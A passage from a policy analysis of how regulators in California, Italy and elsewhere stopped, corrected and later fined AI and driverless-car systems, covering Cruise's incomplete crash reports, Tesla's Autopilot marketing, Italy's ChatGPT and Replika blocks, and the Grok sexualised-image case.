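Italian authorities can stop a system without a conviction, as the country's data protection authority did when it blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika. The new crime may still affect how much operators are willing to tell such an authority.

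### Three starting points for liability

| Country | Liability begins when | What must result | What a prompt correction achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Managers know, or should know, that a product is injuring people and don't act | An injury | It prevents liability for failing to stop later injuries |
| China | A provider refuses a regulator's order to correct | Serious consequences | It prevents liability under article 286-1 altogether |
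| Italy | A developer omits a required safeguard | A danger | It may shorten the sentence |

Suppose a developer releases a high-risk system in January and, through gross negligence, leaves out a required safeguard, which immediately endangers people. In March its managers learn that the system is injuring users, and in September a regulator orders a correction. In Italy the developer's staff may be guilty from January. The German duty to recall begins in March, and the Chinese offence can't begin before September.

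If the managers correct the system in April, the Chinese rule never applies. In Germany they have met their duty to recall, though prosecutors could still charge them with negligently causing injuries by releasing the system. In Italy the offence was complete before they knew about the injuries, so April is too late to avoid it.

The Italian rule gives developers the clearest reason to take care before release, when harm is usually easiest to prevent. The German duty is better at speeding up a recall, because managers face the threat of punishment from the moment they can act on the danger, and the threat grows if more people are hurt. But prosecutors must prove what the managers knew and what caused each injury, and in the leather-spray case the final judgment came almost seven years after the recall.

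## Cruise and Tesla before California's motor vehicle regulator

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can stop a company's driverless cars without convicting or fining anyone, because the cars need its permit. It did this in October 2023 to Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned. Losing a permit can cost a company more than a fine, so the risk of losing one might also discourage it from admitting a fault. Two years later the DMV threatened to suspend Tesla's licences, but gave the company time to avoid suspension by correcting its marketing.

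Much of what outsiders know about events inside Cruise comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it didn't interview any regulators.

### From the collision to the recall

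At about 9:29 pm on October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a San Francisco crossing, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

By 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer had worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this in an online chat with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where the finding came up again, and someone posted the complete 45-second video in the chat at 6:28.

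Cruise briefed officials throughout that day. At 10:30 it met NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, but the video kept failing and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 pm. Less than an hour later it filed a written crash report that left out the dragging.

The DMV, whose meeting began at 11:30, later said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended said Cruise had shown the full video, though with interruptions, and a check of the computer was inconclusive. Both sides agree that Cruise's staff didn't describe the dragging. That afternoon, city transport, police and fire officials watched the video without interruption. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes.

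On October 10 the DMV asked for a longer video with all nine camera views. Three days later Cruise showed it a six-camera version without the clearest angles, then uploaded the original 45-second video when officials objected. At a meeting on October 16, officials accused the company of misleading them.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, with immediate effect. Its reasons were that the cars might respond dangerously after hitting a pedestrian and that Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge their safety. Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023), the suspension also ended Cruise's driverless passenger service because that service depended on the DMV's permit.

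On October 27 Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets. On November 2 it filed a recall covering 950 driverless systems. It had developed a software update that would have kept the car still after the collision, and it promised to install the update before resuming driverless service. Cruise acknowledged in the recall report that the car had pulled the woman forward. The next day, at GM's urging, it added this to an updated crash report to NHTSA, having left it out of its two earlier crash reports.

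### How much time the silence cost

Cruise could have stopped the cars itself on October 3. Its safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided the evidence didn't justify grounding it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". The accident was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. Quinn Emanuel's account of the decision doesn't mention any fear of a penalty.

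The missing information can explain less than half of the three weeks before the suspension. The DMV had the full video by October 13 but took another 11 days to act, so a frank briefing on October 3 might have brought the suspension forward by up to ten days. NHTSA had the video on the first afternoon but didn't open its investigation until October 16.

### Why nobody mentioned the dragging

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. There is good evidence of confusion. The chief legal officer said he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. The paralegal who wrote the first report to NHTSA hadn't heard about it either. A week later, the paralegal asked colleagues for news of the incident and the injured woman. One replied "no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition,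 and the paralegal told NHTSA there were no updates.

Some staff knew how the car had moved, so confusion doesn't explain their silence. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a senior lawyer called the movement the "biggest issue". The team planned what to say if the regulator asked about it, but decided to play the video and wait for questions. When the video failed, they still said nothing about the movement. At 12:40 that afternoon engineers showed senior managers a chart of the car's movements, but nobody called the regulators back.

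Concern about the press affected what Cruise told the public. Early news reports blamed its car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Senior managers learned of the dragging that morning but decided not to change their public statement, partly because they thought a correction would damage their credibility. The communications team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's preoccupation with the press also distorted its briefings to regulators.

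The evidence that Cruise feared for its permits is more circumstantial. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices on October 3 to discuss expanding the San Francisco fleet. Employees later said, second-hand, that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging and had remarked that "we dodged a bullet". But none of the messages Quinn Emanuel quotes proposes hiding the dragging to protect a permit. Cruise also sent the full video to NHTSA and showed it to city officials on the same day, which it is unlikely to have done if it was planning to conceal the dragging.

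Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Neither account settles whether Cruise intended to mislead, because Cruise paid for Quinn Emanuel's review and accepted responsibility for the charge as part of a deal to avoid prosecution.

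The most likely explanation is that Cruise's staff were used to answering only what regulators asked, and worries about headlines and expansion gave them little reason to say more. Dan Luu, an engineer who summarised the report, thought the conduct it condemned was normal at technology companies and probably more open than that of most large ones. If he is right, other AI developers may have the same habit.

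### A suspension can discourage candour

In the earlier model, the penalty for the original fault, *F*, was a fine. But if admitting a fault leads a regulator to suspend a company's fleet, the lost business has the same effect on the company's decision as a fine, even if the regulator only wants to protect the public. For Cruise, the suspension was a much greater threat than the fines. It closed the driverless service in California and halted plans to expand it, and in December the company announced it was cutting 24% of its workforce. Cruise later paid three fines totaling about $2.1 million.

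Cruise's staff saw even an investigation as a punishment. In notes for an October 13 call with NHTSA, they described the kind of inquiry the agency was about to open as a "punitive means to gather information" that would harm the company's reputation.

A safe harbour can't fully remove this deterrent. A regulator can waive a fine for a company that reports promptly, but it can't leave dangerous cars on the road as a reward for honesty. It can limit a stop to the dangerous cars and conditions, and it can say in advance what would end the stop, since an operator that can't tell how long a stop will last has more reason to avoid one. The DMV partly did this by listing what Cruise had to supply, including an analysis of the accident's cause and evidence that it had tested its changes. AI law rarely goes even this far. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found that only seven contained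 binding requirements on stopping a system, and that none gave a complete account of when it could restart.

A regulator can also extend a suspension when a company conceals faults. Under the DMV's list, Cruise had to explain why it hadn't initially shared complete data, so a software fix alone would not restore its permit. Cruise had developed the fix by November 2, but its driverless service was still suspended in late January. Lost trust probably explains some of the delay, although the DMV would have needed to check the fix anyway.

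Cruise was unlikely to keep the dragging secret in any case, because too many employees and city officials knew about it. Forbes reported it on October 6, quoting a local politician. In the model's terms, the chance of discovery, *p*, was close to one, so even a moderate penalty for concealment should have made disclosure the better choice. Cruise's staff don't seem to have made this calculation, and a penalty can't influence people who don't consider it.

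### Fines for incomplete reports

The authorities removed the danger long before they imposed any fines.

| Date | Measure | Days after the collision |
|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permit | 22 |
| October 27, 2023 | Cruise tells NHTSA it is pausing driverless operations everywhere | 25 |
| November 2, 2023 | Cruise files the recall | 31 |
| June 20, 2024 | The utilities commission accepts a $112,500 settlement | 262 |
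| September 26, 2024 | NHTSA signs a consent order for $1.5 million | 360 |
| November 14, 2024 | The Justice Department announces a $500,000 criminal fine | 409 |

The utilities commission opened its case in December 2023. A Cruise employee had phoned one of the commission's analysts the day after the collision but didn't mention the dragging, and the commission didn't receive the full video until October 19. The employee said he had offered to show the analyst the video, but she denied this in a sworn statement. The commission also objected to a blog post in which Cruise said it had "proactively shared information" with regulators.

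Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and asked for mediation. A judge refused because Cruise, as the only party, would in effect be negotiating with itself (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024). Cruise then raised its offer to $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum. The commission accepted the settlement on June 20 (California Public Utilities Commission, *Monthly Activity Report*, 2024). SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) criticised the commission for relying on a report Cruise had paid for, although the city's transport agency had asked for an independent inquiry.

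The federal fine was for incomplete crash reports, not the software fault. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required Cruise to report regularly for at least two years on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. The agency announced the order on September 30 (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*).

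Cruise reached the criminal settlement on November 14 (Shepardson, 2024, *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report*). Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years and credited Cruise with cooperating, publishing the results of its internal investigation and parting with the employees responsible. Cruise did all of this after the suspension.

All three fines were delay penalties in the model's sense, because they punished Cruise for what it failed to tell the authorities after the collision. They also show how to avoid a weakness in the GM case, where prosecutors had to rely largely on misleading statements and would have struggled if the company had said nothing. NHTSA's crash form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so leaving out the dragging was itself a violation. The commission's rule against misleading it covers omissions too, and doesn't require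 proof of intent.

The fines were small. According to SFist, Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, almost four times as much as the three fines combined. The cars had been off the road for almost eight months before the first fine, so the fines can mainly affect how carefully companies report future crashes.

### Tesla's two months to change its marketing

The DMV's case against Tesla concerned advertising. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla marketed driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021, although the cars could not drive themselves. The DMV says it made its accusations in November 2023. Tesla later changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" but kept "Autopilot". According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after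 dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016.

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. On December 16 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would take effect. Bloomberg's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) put the delay at 90 days. California was Tesla's biggest US market, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

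On February 17, 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and had avoided both suspensions (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

The judge's proposed suspension would have lasted 30 days whatever Tesla did, so it was mainly a punishment. The DMV made it conditional, so Tesla would lose sales only if it failed to make the correction. This turned the suspension into a penalty for further delay, much like an order-first rule. Tesla had kept the name through two years of proceedings, then dropped it within about two months of receiving a deadline. Bad publicity may have contributed, but the timing suggests the threatened suspension mattered.

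Tesla's advertisements were public, so the company had nothing to hide. This makes *p* and *q* equal in the model, and Tesla only had to compare the cost of new marketing with the loss of 30 days' sales in California. The case supports using conditional penalties to correct a problem the regulator already knows about, but it can't show whether such penalties encourage companies to reveal hidden problems.

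Changing the name was also easier and less urgent than repairing a dangerous car. It did not alter the software, which Tesla's 2023 recall had dealt with separately. The DMV could reasonably give Tesla 60 days to change a misleading name, even though such names may encourage drivers to trust a system too much, but it could not have given Cruise that long to fix cars that might drag another pedestrian.

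The conditional suspension also had a drawback, because it let Tesla keep whatever sales the names had brought it since 2021. The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, by contrast, lets the agency recover such gains. A company that expects similar treatment may continue a profitable practice until it receives a final warning.

In a case like Cruise's, a regulator could ground the cars immediately because of the danger, but withhold any penalty for an incomplete briefing if the company supplied the missing facts within a day or two. Under that policy, the employees who knew the video had failed would have had a reason to call the DMV on the afternoon of October 3.

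## ChatGPT and Replika in Italy: blocked first, fined later

In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT and Replika in Italy before deciding whether either company had broken the law. It then listed the corrections each company had to make to end its block, and fined the companies 19 and 26 months after the blocks began. Unlike in the Cruise case, where one agency suspended the permit and others imposed the fines, the Garante did both, so each company had to negotiate its corrections with the body that could later punish it.

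### A month without ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Italian data protection authority's later decision to fine OpenAI, records that the company fixed the bug the same day, notified the Irish data protection authority on March 23 and told the affected users on March 24. OpenAI didn't notify the Italian authority, which learned of the bug from the press and began to examine the whole service.

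On March 30 the authority's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order was based on Article 58 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets national authorities temporarily limit or ban data processing. The authority suspected that OpenAI had no legal ground for training its models on personal data and hadn't told people it was doing so. It also objected that ChatGPT made false statements about people and that children could sign up without an age check.

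The order took effect immediately, and the authority opened an inquiry at the same time, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The president can act alone in an emergency, but Il Foglio (2023) explained that the order would lapse unless the authority's four-member board confirmed it within a month. The board confirmed it on April 8.

OpenAI can't run a chatbot without processing what its users type, so it blocked access from Italy. It also offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Its executives met the authority's board by video on April 5, and six days later Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. Seven were due by April 30, and the authority would suspend the block once OpenAI had met them. The table combines conditions that overlap.

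| What the authority required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| A notice about the use of personal data for training, visible before registration | April 30 | Published a notice and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
| Ways for users and non-users to object to the use of their data | April 30 | Provided online forms |
| A way to correct false statements about a person or, failing that, delete the data | April 30 | Took requests by form or email, but was still researching how to make corrections |
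| A new legal ground for training on users' data: consent or "legitimate interest" | April 30 | Chose legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent |
| An age gate to exclude anyone who gave an age under 18 | April 30 | Excluded under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed |
| A plan for verifying users' ages | May 31, for use by September 30 | Chose Yoti, an outside age-checking company |
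| A campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the authority | May 15 | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without the authority's agreement |

On April 28 OpenAI reported that it had met the seven conditions due that month, and ChatGPT returned to Italy.

### Making corrections without admitting fault

The GDPR gives authorities separate powers to limit data processing, order corrections and impose fines. In March 2023 the Italian authority found only that ChatGPT might be breaking the law, and in April it accepted OpenAI's offer to make changes and did not ask the company to admit a violation. OpenAI could therefore add an age gate before anyone had settled whether the law required one. In its written defence the following year, OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification and that it had complied voluntarily.

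The authority kept its power to punish by stating in the April order that the inquiry would continue and could lead to further measures. It also reserved the right to take urgent action again if the corrections were inadequate.

When the authority eventually fined OpenAI, it judged the faults as they stood on March 30, 2023, and treated later corrections as a reason to reduce the fine, so an operator in this position has little to lose by making corrections.

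Some of OpenAI's earlier work, however, counted against it. In January 2023 its lawyers had begun documenting a legal ground for training, and they finished a draft on February 24. The authority took this work as evidence that OpenAI had meant to offer ChatGPT in Europe, and the draft's date as a sign that it had documented no legal ground before the November 2022 launch. At General Motors, fear of creating evidence discouraged employees from taking notes. But the GDPR requires a company to be able to prove compliance, so having no records would have hurt OpenAI too.

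### The fine and the Rome court

The authority brought formal charges on January 26, 2024, and decided on a fine of €15 million on November 2. It announced the fine on December 20. The total was about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue for 2023, and had three parts:

- €9 million for the original faults: the missing legal ground, inadequate notices and lack of age checks
- €5.68 million for failing to run the information campaign as ordered
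- €320,000 for not notifying the Italian authority of the data breach

The last two amounts, 40% of the total, are delay penalties. The authority kept the fine for the breach low partly because OpenAI had fixed the bug quickly and at least notified another authority. It also ordered a new six-month information campaign.

OpenAI asked the court in Rome to annul the fine and the campaign. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Italian authority no longer had jurisdiction when it issued the decision.

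Under the GDPR, a company based in the European Union deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main office, even when its services cross borders. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, 20 days after the Italian charges. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The court disagreed and held that the Italian authority should have transferred the pending case to Ireland.

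Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, two legal scholars cited in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, pointed out that the court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The annulment did not undo the 2023 corrections. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that the block brought concrete changes within weeks, even though it produced no lasting fine. If the authority had waited to demand corrections until it was ready to fine OpenAI, it might have lost both.

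But the authority also lost its fine because of the long gap. On the court's reasoning, it had the power to issue a final decision before February 15, 2024, which gave it more than ten months after the block. A regulator can separate a fine from an urgent order without leaving so much time for the operator's legal position to change.

The court noted that the GDPR lets a national authority take urgent provisional measures even when another country's authority has the lead. So Italy could block a chatbot whose operator is based in Ireland, while the Irish authority would normally decide on any fine.

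### What Replika hadn't fixed

Replika, a chatbot made by the American company Luka, lets users create a virtual friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner. On February 2, 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, the authority's president used the same emergency power against Replika, citing risks to children. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the service asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, exposed children to the risk of sexually explicit replies, and didn't block users who said they were minors. Luka promptly cut off access from Italy.

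On March 31 Luka reported that it had added an age gate, stopped rejected users from immediately trying another date of birth, and updated its privacy policy. It asked the authority to lift the block that day, and asked again in April. In June it offered to remove sexual conversations for users in Italy. The authority set six conditions on June 22, several of them covering changes Luka had already reported. On July 14 Luka said it had met all six and would apply the changes when it reopened the service in Italy.

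The authority fined Luka €5 million in a decision dated April 10, 2025, which it announced in Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025) on May 19. Luka appealed. The authority based the violations on the service as it stood on the day of the block, but it had also tested the current version and found faults that Luka still hadn't corrected:

- The privacy policy still had gaps and could mislead users about whether their data went to the United States.
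- A child who had signed up with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep using the service.
- A user who failed the age check could get round the 24-hour wait by using a private browser window and a new email address, even one that didn't exist.
- The system asked users to confirm their age only if they gave particular signals, such as clearly stating that they were under 18, and missed other strong signs.

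Luka had added a way to flag inappropriate replies, but the authority couldn't tell whether flagging one had any effect. The authority gave Luka 30 days to correct the privacy policy and age checks, and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

Luka had already described the last of the age-check weaknesses in a July 2023 letter: the system asked for confirmation when users identified themselves as minors. The order to correct it came 21 months later. The regulator could have tested the age check in minutes by trying to sign up with a false birthday. Testing a correction is much quicker than deciding who was to blame for the original fault, so a regulator shouldn't wait until the fine to test.

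### Where the time went

| Step | ChatGPT | Days after block | Replika | Days after block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | March 30, 2023 | 0 | February 2, 2023 | 0 |
| Authority sets conditions | April 11, 2023 | 12 | June 22, 2023 | 140 |
| Company reports meeting the conditions for its return | April 28, 2023 | 29 | July 14, 2023 | 162 |
| Authority decides on the fine | November 2, 2024 | 583 | April 10, 2025 | 798 |
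| Authority announces the fine | December 20, 2024 | 631 | May 19, 2025 | 837 |

After the authority set its conditions, OpenAI took 17 days to report that it had met them, and Luka took 22. The two blocks differed in length mostly because Luka waited longer for its conditions. The authority may have had good reasons to take longer over a chatbot that offered sexual conversations, but the length of a block can depend as much on the regulator as on the operator.

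Italy fined OpenAI 554 days after the company reported its corrections, and Luka 636 days after it reported its own. The fines therefore can't have prompted those corrections, but the prospect of a fine might have.

### Whether the block was itself a penalty

Lost business may have made the block work like a fine, as it did with Cruise's suspension. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, but OpenAI had begun charging for its paid version only in February and told the authority that its revenue was small. OpenAI may have worried more that other countries would also block ChatGPT. On April 13 the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

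Whatever the block cost OpenAI, the total grew each day until the company made the required changes. This made the block more like a penalty for delay than a fine for the original fault, so it should have sped up the corrections. OpenAI met the conditions for ending the block two days early, but failed to run the campaign properly once the service was back. This fits the prediction only loosely, because OpenAI also announced its age-verification system before the September deadline without a block in place, and it blamed the campaign's failure on a misunderstanding and its lack of marketing staff.

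OpenAI probably also expected a fine. The April order left that possibility open, and the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. This prospect evidently didn't stop it from making changes. But anyone could read its privacy policy or see that the sign-up page had no age check, so correcting these faults didn't make them easier to discover. In the model, a fine for the original fault then gives the operator no reason to delay. Neither Italian case shows how a company would behave if a correction revealed something it had hidden.

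The corrections were also fairly easy, because OpenAI could publish notices, add forms and ask for a date of birth without retraining its model. It made less progress with false statements about people. The authority still considered that problem far from resolved when it referred the issue to Ireland in November 2024. A fault in how a model behaves could take much longer to fix, and the regulator would then have to keep the block in place for months or accept a partial correction.

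### Whether blocking the whole service was proportionate

Il Foglio called the ChatGPT order rather disruptive because it in effect closed the service to Italy. *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale*, a legal article that discusses the order, weighs data protection against freedom of expression and freedom of enterprise. Antonio (2023), a contributor to an Italian mailing list, complained that the authority hadn't explained why the order was urgent. OpenAI had fixed the bug ten days before the order, and ChatGPT had been available for four months. OpenAI later said it had received no complaints during that time.

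The block also did little for people whose data OpenAI had already used for training, because the same model kept running in other countries. The right to object did help them, and the authority could have required OpenAI to offer it by a deadline, with a daily fine for missing it.

The authority replied in its fining decision that the risks were serious and widespread, because OpenAI might have collected data about almost anyone in Italy, without most of them knowing, and children could receive answers unsuitable for their age. It did not count the short duration of the violations in OpenAI's favour, because they had ended only when it intervened. The authority had also been willing to reconsider the block within two weeks, once OpenAI offered specific changes.

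This is a good argument for stopping Replika, which offered sexual conversations without checking that its users were adults. It is a weaker argument for blocking ChatGPT's adult users, who lost the whole service for a month, mainly over missing notices and opt-outs. The Rome court didn't consider whether the block was proportionate, because OpenAI had challenged only the fine and the campaign. A narrower order could have closed ChatGPT to new users until it had an age gate, and barred OpenAI from training on Italian conversations until it had published a proper notice. That would have kept some commercial pressure on the company and let existing users continue. However, children who already had accounts would have remained exposed until OpenAI checked their ages.

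## Grok's sexualised images: bans, investigations and a criminal case at once

Authorities in Europe, Asia and the United States acted over Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, within about five weeks of one another, and prosecutors in Paris were among the first. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, acted largely alone against ChatGPT and Replika. The Grok case gives some evidence of how a company responds when regulators want a fault corrected while prosecutors are investigating it as a crime.

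In late December 2025, people on X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress or sexualise photographs of real people, mostly women, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok published about three million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, according to Libnanews' *Grok*. That is roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 appeared to show children, according to Playtech.ro's *Companiile lui Elon Musk, date în judecată din cauza imaginilor sexuale*. These figures are estimates, and not every sexualised image was illegal. The research group AI Forensics found that 53% of the images it studied showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

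### Restrictions and official steps by date

| Date in 2026 | What X and xAI did | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | | Paris prosecutors add the images to an existing investigation of X |
| January 5 | | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gives X until January 9 to explain itself |
| January 9 | X answers Ofcom and limits Grok's image tool in public replies to paying users | |
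| January 10–11 | | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok |
| January 12 | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| January 14 | X announces limits on images of real people in revealing clothing | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| January 16 | | California's attorney general sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter |
| January 23 | | Malaysia lifts its block |
| January 26 | | The European Commission opens a formal investigation of X |
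| February 1 | | Indonesia lifts its block conditionally |
| February 3 | | French police search X's Paris office |

The company first blamed its users. At the start of January, X's safety account warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* reports that Grok also lost its media tab. This made the images harder to browse but didn't stop Grok from making them.

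Storey's *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* describes the two January 14 restrictions. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for both paying and non-paying users. It also promised to stop people from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where this was illegal.

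### What prompted the restrictions

The January 9 limit came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, the same day three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. The stronger restrictions came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, four days after Indonesia's block, and within hours of California's announcement. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, had also called the tool "disgusting and shameful" in Parliament that day. With so many pressures at once, the dates can't show which one mattered most.

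The January 14 statement is more informative because it limited a restriction to countries where the images were illegal. A company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to do this, since bad publicity spreads across borders. Legal risk evidently influenced the restriction's design, though the risk could have been of a block, a regulator's fine or a prosecution.

The authorities also differed in how quickly they could stop Grok themselves. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it within days. Ofcom would have had to ask a court to order internet providers to block X, or payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from it (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). A court can grant such an order on an interim basis, but only if it is proportionate, and Ofcom signalled caution about using this power (Figueiredo, 2026, *X under formal UK probe over Grok’s sexualized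 images*). In Britain, X was therefore responding mainly to the threat of later action.

### Whether the criminal investigation changed the response

Paris prosecutors had been investigating X since January 2025, initially over its algorithms. The offence they added on January 2 carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. The prosecutors also suspected X of complicity in distributing child abuse images, among other crimes.

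The February search came 20 days after the main restrictions, so it can't have prompted them. The investigation itself may have prompted them, because it already covered Grok's images a week before X first limited the image tool. There is no sign that it slowed X's response. Grok had posted the images in public, so restricting the tool revealed little that investigators couldn't already see. In the earlier model, *p* and *q* were about equal, and fear of punishment gave X no reason to delay a correction.

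X answered Ofcom by the deadline, but Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, didn't attend when French prosecutors summoned them for interviews on April 20. Companies must answer Ofcom's formal requests accurately or face fines, as Ofcom pointed out in a February update. The French interviews were voluntary, and Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026) explains that anything the two said would go on record and could have legal consequences. It was natural for people facing possible charges to stay away, as it was for the pipeline employees in Bellingham who declined to talk to safety investigators.

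The Grok case does not explain all of this reticence. Musk had called the French investigation "politically motivated" in July 2025, months before the images appeared. Outsiders also cannot judge how frank X was with Ofcom, because Ofcom cited a legal exemption when asked for X's reply under freedom of information law.

In March 2026 the prosecutors also told US authorities that someone may have orchestrated the scandal to raise the value of X and xAI, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. No court has tested this suspicion. If it were true, leniency for prompt correction would have had little effect at the start, because the company would have been profiting from the fault, as Boeing did by keeping pilot training cheap.

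### Whether the restrictions worked

In early February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects hadn't consented, according to Boursorama's *La Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX d'Elon Musk*. The restrictions announced three weeks earlier were therefore incomplete at best. Users could also use a VPN, which disguises their location, to get round a limit that applied only in certain countries.

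In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on Grok's platform. Correcting this means finding and deleting images the system has already made, which is a separate task from stopping it generating new ones. xAI maintains that it strengthened its safeguards after the first abuses so that Grok refuses such requests, and that the users responsible had deliberately broken its rules.

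Ofcom ran its own tests in February and March, using accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. This was much sooner than in the Replika case, where the Italian authority reported remaining faults only when it imposed its fine. But Ofcom's October update gave no results from the tests, so the public cannot yet tell from them whether the restrictions worked.

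### How Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks

Malaysia restored access after 12 days, when its communications regulator said that X had introduced the required safety measures. Indonesia waited 22 days. Its communications ministry restored access after X sent a letter describing steps to prevent misuse, and warned that it could block Grok again if it found further violations.

Both governments used access to their markets to obtain changes without first deciding whether to punish anyone. They were weaker at checking those changes. Reuters' test came within days of Indonesia's decision and showed that Grok's safeguards still failed. It doesn't prove that X broke its promises to either country, because the restrictions varied by location. But a regulator could have tried similar prompts from a local account before lifting its block, and published the results.

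### The investigations since then

By early December 2026, none of the investigations in the table had led to a penalty for the images.

According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so it was left to investigate X. British law restricts action against standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom could therefore fine X but not xAI, the company that could change the model, even though Musk controlled both.

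Ofcom did obtain one quick correction. It found that some users who hadn't proved their age could still see pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that X made immediate changes when told. In October, 275 days after opening the case, Ofcom set aside the parts about protecting children from pornography without making findings on them, and concentrated on illegal content. In effect, it rewarded the prompt fix by narrowing the investigation, although it reserved the right to return to the subject. That is reasonable if the fix works, but it leaves undecided whether X broke the law on this point.

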